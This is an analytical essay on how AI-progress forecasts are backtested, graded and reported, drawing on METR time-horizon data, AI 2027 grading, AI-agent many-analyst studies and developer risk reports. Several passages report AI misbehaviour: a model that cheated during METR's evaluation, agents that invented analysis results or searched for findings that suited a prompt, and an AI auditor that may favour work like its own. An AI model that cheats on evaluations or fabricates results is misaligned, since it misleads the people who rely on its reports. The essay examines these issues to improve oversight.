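The team used release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings for their real forecasts. That method came second, but it has the advantage that almost every leading AI model has a rating. The ranking is uncertain anyway, because each test period contained few leading models. The smallest of the six errors also probably understates that method's true error, since one of six equally good methods would still come out ahead by luck.

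In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues forecast the scores of AI agents for January 2026. They made one forecast for agents with basic software around the model and one for agents with the best public software, because this software greatly affects the score. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the team's simple tools and 62% with the best public ones. Epoch AI has since reported the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median predictions of the 421 people in the AI forecasting survey mentioned earlier.

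| Benchmark | Forecast, basic set-up | Forecast, best set-up | Survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert) | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The forecasts for the best set-up were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench, a typical error of about 12 points, which is not much worse than the backtest suggested. The RE-Bench forecast was less accurate. Its central estimate was that AI would match the human experts around December 2026. AI matched them about a year earlier, although the final score covers only five of the seven tasks. The actual date was inside the 95% interval, but that interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so this is only weak evidence that the forecast was sound.

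Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious, because they fitted them mostly to AI models that predated reasoning models. Two of the three results fit that explanation. The exception is SWE-bench Verified, where both the curve and the survey predicted scores that were too high. Epoch AI thinks that 5–10% of the benchmark's problems contain errors, so scores may level off near 90%, whereas the fitted curve could rise to 100%.

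### What limits a backtest

There are few leading AI models, and some of Pimpale and colleagues' test periods lasted only two months. Such a test provides little evidence of how accurate forecasts are several years ahead. It is also hard to check whether a forecaster's intervals are well calibrated. Even if someone's 80% intervals are, the chance that seven or fewer out of ten independent forecasts contain the outcome is about one in three.

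Overlapping forecasts make the sample look larger than it is. If an analyst backtests 24 one-year forecasts, made monthly over two years, they together cover only three years of outcomes. A single surprise, such as the arrival of reasoning models, can make 12 of them wrong, and the analyst should not count it as 12 separate failures.

Revised benchmarks are a more awkward problem. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the horizons of seven AI models on METR's older and newer task sets by fitting

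log2(new horizon) = α + β × log2(old horizon)

If the revision had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, β would be 1. Costa found 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39, so a doubling on the old tasks corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones. A correct forecast on the old scale would therefore look too slow on the new one. Dividing METR's old doubling times of 165 and 109 days by 1.206 gives 137 and 90 days, close to the 131 and 89 that METR got after the revision. However, seven AI models are too few to estimate β precisely. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure from β = 1 would take about 31 models.

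Only seven of the 62 AI models in Costa's records have both a METR horizon and a public estimate of training compute, which leaves very little data for backtesting a forecast that derives one from the other. METR also produced 52 of the 71 measurements in the records. If its tasks share a bias, fitting a forecast to METR's past results and scoring it on later ones will not reveal that bias.

### Grading published forecasts

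Grading a forecast after the fact keeps hindsight out of the forecasting method, because the forecaster did not know the outcome. But the grade still depends on how the grader calculates it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

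The 65% figure is the average of the category averages. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The forecasters preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they consider less informative about AI's abilities. Their argument is reasonable, and the method makes their scenario look worse, which is some reassurance that they did not choose it to favour their scenario.

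The choice matters for anyone who uses the grade to update the forecast. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Dividing the months from April 2025 by the pace stretches the timetable:

| Way of combining the predictions | Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, lowest result | 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| Published overall figure | 65% | December 2027 | mid-2029 |
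| Mean of single predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of single predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The date for superintelligence moves by a year and a half even though the evidence is the same. The AI Futures Project would also add some delay for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moves its own result to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

A forecast's grade also depends on which version of the forecast is compared with reality. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the original simulation, but only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve on the AI 2027 website. Readers who had relied on the website would reasonably use the second figure.

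Errors in the starting level can look like errors in the pace. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, someone who appears to be one of the graders attributes the low grade of 17% for AI's speed-up of research mostly to a revised estimate of the level. For example, if the speed-up is forecast to rise from 1.2 to 1.4 in a year and actually rises from 1.1 to 1.3, the growth matches the forecast. But measuring from the forecast's starting point gives a rise from 1.2 to 1.3, half the predicted pace.

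The survey's revenue question has the same problem. The median prediction for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. But the survey gave people an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The median prediction therefore implied growth by a factor of 3.4, while revenue actually grew by a factor of 4.8. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated baseline accounts for about half of the error.

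How good a forecast looks can depend on how it is scored. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in several areas. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. If a median above 50% counts as a yes, the forecasters got two of the three right. Their Brier score was 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show whether they forecast well, whichever score is used.

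Grading a forecast's inputs can be more useful than grading its date. In the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, a reader quotes Scott Alexander's review of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast. Alexander says Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing power but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was 200%. Compounded over five years, those rates produce results that differ by a factor of 65. She based her estimate mainly on progress on one old image-recognition task, a choice of data that an outsider could have questioned in 2020.

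### Recovery tests

A recovery test can show whether a forecast missed because of a flawed method or chance, which a backtest can't do because nobody knows the true trend behind real measurements. The analyst invents a trend, simulates data from it with realistic noise, runs the whole method on the simulated data and checks whether it finds the trend. Repeating this a thousand times shows how far the estimates are off on average, how much they vary, and how often the confidence intervals contain the true value.

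Such a test can catch faults like METR's fitting mistake. An analyst could invent AI models with known horizons and slopes, simulate their passes and fails on METR's real tasks, and fit the curves as usual. If the fit included the penalty term, the fitted slopes and horizons would differ consistently from the invented ones.

Recovery tests also show what an analyst cannot learn from a data set. Suppose the first doubling of the horizon takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Suppose also that METR measures 12 AI models, evenly spaced over two years, with a typical error of a factor of 1.4. The analyst adds a squared term to the logarithmic trend and tests it at the usual 5% level. This case is simple enough to calculate with a formula instead of a simulation, and the analyst would detect the acceleration only about 8% of the time. With no acceleration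 at all, the test would still give a false alarm 5% of the time. With 24 AI models over four years, the same test would detect the acceleration almost every time. An analyst who finds no significant acceleration in two years of such data has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the trend is accelerating.

A method that passes a simulation test may still fail on real data, because the simulation contains only the kinds of noise the analyst thought of. The test cannot detect unrepresentative tasks or a growth pattern nobody simulated.

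### Giving one data set to many teams

In a many-analyst study, separate teams answer the same question with the same data. The best-known example is from 2018, when Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to nearly three times the odds (2.93). Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant bias.

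A many-analyst study takes options from many people, so it includes some that the original analyst would never have listed in a multiverse grid. The drawback is that it takes a lot of work. A finance study with 164 teams took roughly 27 person-years.

### AI agents as analysts

AI agents make such studies far cheaper. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 analyses run using four AI models and three data sets, including the red-card data and METR's trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down. An AI auditor rejected about a third of the analyses for faults such as invented results. The results of the remaining 3,303 still varied widely. On a question about television news and political views, even the direction of the effect varied.

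Bertran and colleagues also changed the prompts. They told some agents that the hypothesis was probably false, told others that it was probably true, and instructed others to search for the analysis that best supported it. The share of agents that called the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the prompt that pushed hardest for support than with the most sceptical one, depending on the data set. Most of this difference came from asking agents to search, while telling them what to expect had a modest effect.

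The auditor removed more than half of the analyses from agents instructed to search, but those that passed still leaned towards the hypothesis. A forecaster who wants an early or late date can similarly request a hundred competent analyses and publish the one that best supports it. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their prompts along with their code, which seems like a minimum requirement.

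Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents running on two Claude models the same stock-market data and six hypotheses. The estimates often split according to a single choice. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%.

They then let other agents review the reports. Many agents revised their work, but the spread hardly changed. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced the spread by 80–99% among those whose measures converged, mostly because they imitated those reports. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement after agents have read each other's work is therefore poor evidence that they have found the right answer.

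Listing the defensible choices once was more efficient than having 150 agents rediscover them. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), the same two researchers had agents list the choices behind 324 finance papers and run 62,409 specifications. On average, 68% of a paper's specifications produced an effect in the published direction, and 25% produced one that was also statistically significant at the 10% level. In 16% of the papers that claimed an effect in a particular direction, whether the claim held depended on a single choice.

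Those figures don't mean that three quarters of the findings are false, because the agents usually had to rebuild the data from newer versions of the original databases and reproduced only 42% of the main estimates to begin with. A true effect can also lose significance when a specification adds noise.

### Whether agents count as independent

If any two analysts' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging n analysts is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

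effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 150 agents and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 2. Adding more agents can never raise it above 1 ÷ ρ.

Nobody has measured ρ for AI forecasts, but agents built on the same AI model tend to make the same analytical choices. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, 87% of the agents on Claude Sonnet used one measure of market efficiency, and every agent on Claude Opus used another. Of the 35 agents on OpenAI's models, 34 measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. None of the Claude agents used the method that 58% of human teams had chosen for a similar study, although the wording of the instructions may have discouraged it.

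Agents on one AI model should therefore count as roughly one analyst who has tried the task many times. Their repeated attempts are useful for finding steps that a written method leaves open. Agents on models from several developers are more independent, but those models may have learned the same conventions from the same textbooks. The auditor also needs to be independent of the agents it checks. Bertran and colleagues' auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it rejected fewer analyses by agents on that model than by agents on any other. The Sonnet agents may have produced the best analyses, or the auditor may have been biased towards work that resembled its own.

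### A study of an AI risk forecast

None of these studies examined a forecast of AI risk. The nearest equivalent is the series of separate reanalyses of METR's data, including the one by Nguyen and Fithian. They are valuable, but each analyst chose a different question, so their disagreements don't show how far careful people would differ on the same one. A proper study could work like this:

1. Fix one question, such as when a public AI model will first reach a 50% horizon of 167 hours on a named version of METR's tasks.
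2. Freeze the data at a past date and keep the later measurements back.
3. Recruit teams with different expectations about AI, and run agents from several developers with neutral, published prompts.
4. Have everyone submit code, a central date and an 80% interval before seeing anyone else's work.
5. Ask reviewers to judge each method without seeing the date it produced.
6. Run every method on simulated data with a known trend, then score the forecasts against the measurements kept back.

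Step two is difficult with AI agents. In Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs, some agents recalled the published answer instead of analysing the data. If an agent's training data extend past the freeze, they may also include the outcomes being forecast. Human teams will know those outcomes too, so the most trustworthy score would come from measurements that nobody has made yet.

The results would show how much uncertainty a single team's interval leaves out. If the teams count equally,

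total variance = average variance within teams + variance between their central dates

Suppose each team's 80% interval extends one year either side of its central date, and the teams' central dates have a standard deviation of one year. If the distributions are roughly normal, the combined 80% interval extends about 1.6 years either side. A forecaster with only one team's result could not tell that the interval should be that much wider.

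## Reporting sensitivity in a risk assessment

Even a thoroughly tested forecast can mislead people if its authors publish only the central date. In a risk assessment, a developer, government or outside evaluator judges how dangerous an AI system is, usually to support a decision such as whether to release it. Few readers will rerun the analysis, so the authors have to explain how much the conclusion depends on their data and modelling choices.

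### A reporting checklist

| What to report | Why readers need it | How its absence shows |
|---|---|---|
| A headline range | The defensible dates may be years apart | The authors give one number, or an interval that covers only sampling error |
| The choices behind the range | Readers cannot judge a result without knowing the data, scoring rule, curve and threshold | Two documents give different values for the same quantity, and readers cannot work out why |
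| The few choices that move it most | Readers learn which disputes matter and where research would help | The authors list many limitations but give no sizes |
| Whether any defensible choice changes the decision | A wide range does little harm if every date in it leads to the same action | The conclusion comes with no account of what would overturn it |
| Which choices the authors fixed beforehand | Authors who choose after seeing the results can favour the answer they want | Thresholds or start dates change between editions, with no result under the old rule |
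| Data and code | Outsiders can test choices that the authors never considered | Critics can dispute the assumptions but cannot recalculate the result |

A risk assessment should give the range before the point estimate, because people tend to quote the first number they see. For example, in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from 2025, METR gave a 50% time horizon of 75 to 350 minutes and put the point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes in brackets.

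To show how an input affects the decision, authors can report its switching value, which is the value at which the decision changes. Suppose a company will build safeguards now if it expects AI to reach a month-long horizon within two years, and the horizon has to double 4.97 times to get there. The switching value for the doubling time is 730 ÷ 4.97, or 147 days. The doubling time is shorter than this in METR's trends since 2023 and 2024 but longer in its full series, so the decision depends on the trend's start date. Readers can compare new estimates of the doubling time with 147 days without repeating the analysis.

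### METR's published measurements

METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol includes several items on this list. METR published the time horizon under all three ways of scoring the runs in which the model cheated, gave intervals for two of the three values, and warned that none of the values was robust. It also addressed the decision, concluding that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy OpenAI uses to set its safeguards.

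But METR did not publish Sol's cheating rate, only how it compared with other AI models' rates. The conclusion also relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared privately, so readers can see the three disputed measurements but not the evidence METR trusted more. METR also did not explain whether its conclusion would hold if the highest value, over 270 hours, were right. That would have been the most useful addition, because 270 hours is well above the one-month threshold in METR's 2025 forecast.

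The table in METR's March 2026 note comes closest to a ready-made sensitivity report. METR describes five sources of uncertainty and estimates how much each could change the measured horizons, though it says the size of the effect is unclear for the fifth, more complex statistical methods. According to the note, the published intervals include uncertainty about the mix of tasks but leave out noise in the task lengths.

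A forecaster still has to convert these sizes into time. With a doubling time of 207 days, the 35% reduction from changing the success curve delays a forecast by about four months. The table does not cover effects on the growth rate, which matter more for distant thresholds.

METR's chart page links to its code and data and includes a dated log of changes going back to March 2025. The log records the correction of 3 March 2026, but the size of the correction appears only in a separate note. Someone who had quoted a February value would learn from the log that it was out of date, but not that the correction might have lowered it by as much as 20%.

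### Anthropic's system cards and risk reports

Developers often summarise their conclusions in words. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released with the model in July 2026, describes the overall risk from misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) as "very low". It also states that Opus 5 is not close to substituting for Anthropic's researchers and does not cross the threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research. A reader would need an estimate of the acceleration, with a range, to judge how secure the conclusion about that threshold is.

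According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the later system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one year, a speed-up of 2 times, so a lower bound of 1.5 doesn't show whether the threshold was met.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's later estimate from benchmark scores of 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range, from 1.3 to 3, is wider than this statistical interval, as it should be if METR is also unsure what the benchmarks measure.

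Only acceleration due to AI counts towards the threshold. One simple way to calculate it is

speed-up due to AI = 1 + AI's share × (total speed-up − 1)

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, in which case the total speed-up has to reach 2.25 before AI's part reaches 2. This switching value is 2 if AI accounts for all of the acceleration and 2.67 if it accounts for 60%. All three values are inside METR's range for the total speed-up, so neither "crossed" nor "not crossed" is a robust answer.

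Several other choices affect the estimate:

- **The AI models included.** thezvi reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.
- **The date of the change.** Rodriguez describes a line that suddenly gets about twice as steep around October 2025. Readers would want to know whether METR chose October before or after seeing the bend, and what an earlier or later month would give.
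- **The measure.** The Indian Express reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. Faster individual work need not speed up the whole company by as much, and people may also misjudge their own productivity.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) handles this well by separating two conclusions. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The first conclusion seems to hold under every reading METR considered plausible, but the second does not. Authors should therefore report sensitivity separately for each conclusion. The threshold matters in practice because, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its AI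 harder to steal and to be monitoring all its internal AI development by the time its models reach that threshold.

METR had found more serious faults in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. In a review published that May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its AI model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI automates all of it. A more precise survey would not have supplied this missing specification.

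### Probability words that have to be combined

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its case about misalignment into claims described in terms such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". It has a section on limitations and lists the changes to Anthropic's policy since the previous report, including a new threshold for automated AI research. Listing the change is good practice. Giving the conclusion under both the old and new thresholds would also show readers whether the change affected it.

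One claim is that severe misalignment, present in all situations but undetected, is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims cover experience with earlier AI models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training these models received, and tests of their behaviour. In each of the four, such misalignment is only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Whether these four pieces of evidence add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose someone starts at even odds, and each piece on its own would lower the probability to 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. If the four are independent, the combined odds are (3/7)^4, which is a probability of about 3%. If all four reflect the same underlying observations, the probability stays at 30%. Readers therefore need to know how much overlap Anthropic assumed, and what probability it means by terms like "very unlikely".

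A change in wording between reports can also reflect less certainty rather than more danger. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes one assessment to increased uncertainty after disclosures about how AI models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Without that explanation, readers might have assumed the new models were more dangerous.

### When authors cannot publish the evidence

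METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey, though Anthropic had shared some of it with METR. METR saw much more in its own October 2026 investigation, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster.

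That is a plausible reason, but authors can still describe what is missing. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can then at least tell which conclusions they have to take on trust.

The terms of a review also matter, because published reviews will look too reassuring as a group if developers can block unfavourable ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could legally stop METR from sharing conclusions that depended on private information. METR understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and reports that the conclusions did not change. METR still advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*,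 disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their work but did neither. For the November reports, Anthropic could redact private information, but METR had the right to reveal that it had done so and whether important findings depended on the missing material. The right to disclose redactions is an improvement that other evaluators could ask for.

### An index rated by the AI it measures

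Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, grades the company's AI research work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction, with human oversight. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that 26% of the work had reached AL4 by August, up from less than 1% in February.

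Anthropic discloses that it used its own AI models to make the ratings, and acknowledges both the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. It reports the headline figure without a range across raters. Because the figure counts work above a cut-off, a slightly stricter or more lenient rater could change it a lot. For example, if the degree of autonomy were normally distributed across the work, moving the cut-off by half a standard deviation would change the figure from 26% to 13% or 44%.

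A consistently lenient rater could not explain the rise from less than 1%, since it would have been lenient in February too. But if Anthropic replaced the rater with a newer AI model between the two months, the change could explain part of the rise. Anthropic could settle this by having the same AI model rate both months, and by publishing the results from an outside model and a sample of human ratings next to its own.

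### What people quote from surveys and official reports

Even if authors publish several results, others may repeat only one. The 2023 survey of AI researchers gave separate dates for automating all tasks and all occupations, with the date for tasks decades earlier. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the survey, taken from the first two pages of Google Scholar results, and found seven that quoted at least one of the dates. Six of these gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

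Seven articles are a small sample, and some authors may have chosen the date for tasks because it fitted their definition of advanced AI. But readers could not have learned from these articles that a similar question in the same survey produced a much later answer. Sarma and colleagues do better in their review for RAND, quoting both dates in the summary and warning that estimates are highly sensitive to definitions and methods.

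Adamczewski advises against reducing the survey to the year with a 50% chance. He recommends giving at least two points of the distribution, for instance that experts consider full automation unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. With more space, he would add the range covering the middle half of the experts' answers. Two points show that the forecast is a distribution, but both come from one way of combining the answers. A careful author would also give the results for each question.

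The International AI Safety Report is a review of the evidence for governments, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 30 countries. The February 2026 edition treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as plausible through 2030. This shows uncertainty about the shape of the trend that a single extrapolated line would leave out. But to plan, governments would also need some idea of how likely each course is, or which early signs would distinguish them.

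Shorter summaries leave out more context. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), which introduced an interim update of the report, reported that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate had grown from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to over two hours in August. A threefold increase in seven months implies a doubling time of about 4.4 months, compared with nearly seven in METR's long-run trend. The 40-minute and two-hour figures are accurate, but a reader who extrapolates from them will predict that AI reaches a given task length much earlier than a reader who uses the full series. The article could have included the long-run doubling time in one more clause.

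### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable AI models, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Four of its requirements concern estimates and uncertainty:

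- **Risk estimates (Measure 3.4).** Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk they identify, using at least state-of-the-art methods. They may express the estimate as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format, and it may be purely qualitative.
- **Timelines (Measure 1.1).** They must estimate when they will have an AI model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. The estimate may be a time range or a probability distribution, and they must justify it, including the underlying assumptions and uncertainties.
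- **Safety margins (Measure 4.1).** In deciding whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a margin for limitations and uncertainties in the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. One example in the Code is the past accuracy of similar assessments.
- **Model reports (Measures 7.2 and 7.3).** They must justify why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They must also explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the AI model and build it into other systems.

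Stating the conditions under which a justification would fail is similar to reporting switching values, and the safety margin links uncertainty to the decision. But a developer could meet the requirement for risk estimates by calling a risk "moderate". None of these measures requires a result under a second method or a list of the choices that matter most. Signatories send the full report to the EU's AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so the public may not see the assumptions.

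### Standards from other fields

Guidance issued in 2010 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives climate scientists a common vocabulary for uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Authors rate their confidence separately, based on the quality of the evidence and how consistent it is. When they give a range, they should explain what determines its upper and lower limits, state their assumptions and estimate the role of structural uncertainty, which is doubt about the form of the forecasting model.

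The IPCC also reports some outcomes outside its main range. In 2021 it projected that sea level would likely rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. It added that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres, because scientists do not understand ice sheets well enough. A forecaster could report a plateau in AI progress, or a sudden acceleration, in the same way.

The probability scale would suit system cards well, but the numbers should appear next to the words every time. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people read the IPCC's terms as less extreme than intended, even when they could consult the definitions.

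EPIFORGE, a checklist from 2021 for research that forecasts epidemics, is closer to what an AI forecaster does. It has 19 items, and these would carry over with little change:

- State whether the forecast was made before the outcome was known.
- Describe where the data came from and every step of processing.
- Publish the data and code, or explain why that is impossible.
- Compare the forecast with a simpler one, such as a straight extension of METR's trend.
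- Explain the uncertainty in non-technical language.
- Put a date and version number on published results.

Two of the checklist's items need adapting for AI forecasts. Evaluators have to keep many of their test tasks private, but they can still release the results for each task. AI forecasters may wait years to measure their accuracy and have only a few outcomes to learn from, whereas epidemic forecasters can measure theirs within weeks. The checklist has no separate item for results under alternative specifications, so AI forecasters would have to add one.

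The UK government's Aqua Book, published by the Treasury in 2015, mostly sets out who is responsible for what in an analysis. It followed a review that the government commissioned after errors in its own calculations forced it to cancel a rail franchise competition in 2012. The Aqua Book separates the roles of commissioning, doing and checking an analysis, and calls for more checking when more is at stake. Analysts have to make clear how uncertainty affects the decision, and commissioners have to make room for that discussion. For AI, this would mean naming who chose the threshold, calculated the result and could block publication. The power to block publication matters more for AI than in government, because the developer often owns the evidence and benefits from a reassuring answer.

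### Do caveats get ignored or cause delay?

A common objection to this disclosure is that nobody will read it, and press coverage of METR's November report gives some support. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* opens with the finding that Anthropic is developing its systems "roughly twice as quickly" as a year ago. The reservations come later, under a subheading that describes the report as "peppered with caveats". One is that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that are easy to grade, which affects what the headline figure means. An author who wants such a condition to be reported with the number should put both in the same sentence.

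A more serious objection is that uncertainty gives people an excuse to wait. For decades, tobacco companies stressed doubts about the link between smoking and cancer, and a developer could use a wide range of dates in the same way. Leaving out the range would not solve this, because opponents would find the omitted specifications and use them to discredit the forecast.

A better answer is to decide in advance what to do across the whole range. If a safeguard costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth having when

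probability of the loss > C ÷ L

A safeguard that costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $200 million is worth having at any probability above 5%. If the defensible specifications give probabilities between 10% and 40%, the estimates differ by a factor of four but all justify the safeguard, so the uncertainty is no reason to wait. If the probabilities range from 2% to 40%, the decision depends on the disputed choices, and decision-makers should know that.

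Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that governments plan for a range of AI futures and set concrete triggers for reassessment. One example is AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Such triggers need careful wording. On Anthropic's index, 26% of research work had reached AL4 in August 2026, but more than 90% involved AI at least as a collaborator. Whether Anthropic had already met the trigger depends on which level counts as "substantially" automated.

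Requiring a developer to act whenever any defensible estimate crosses the threshold creates a new incentive to leave out the highest estimates. People outside the company should therefore help decide which specifications are defensible, before anyone calculates the results.

### A one-number forecast rewritten

Suppose a company announced in February 2026, just after METR revised its task set, that "AI will be able to do month-long software tasks by September 2027". The date comes from METR's trend since 2023, starting from Claude Opus 4.5. The company needs a year to build the safeguards it wants in place by then. A short sensitivity statement could replace the announcement:

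> If the trend METR measured continues or accelerates, AI models will be able to complete half of software tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours) sometime between November 2026 and February 2029. The baseline date is September 2027. The choice of start date for the trend matters most. Using data since 2024 gives February 2027, and using data since 2019 gives July 2028. If the tasks AI models can complete are really half as long as METR measured, the baseline moves four months later. If each doubling in task length takes 10% less time than the last, it moves four months earlier. The range is not a probability interval. It leaves out the possibility that progress levels off, and it applies only to tasks like METR's. The safeguards take a year to build. They will be ready in time under 10 of the 12 combinations of assumptions tested if work starts now, and under six if it starts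 in August. Being late would be far worse than being early, so the company is starting now. It fixed the threshold before calculating any dates, but chose the trend's start dates after seeing METR's chart. METR publishes its data and code, and the appendix contains the company's calculation.
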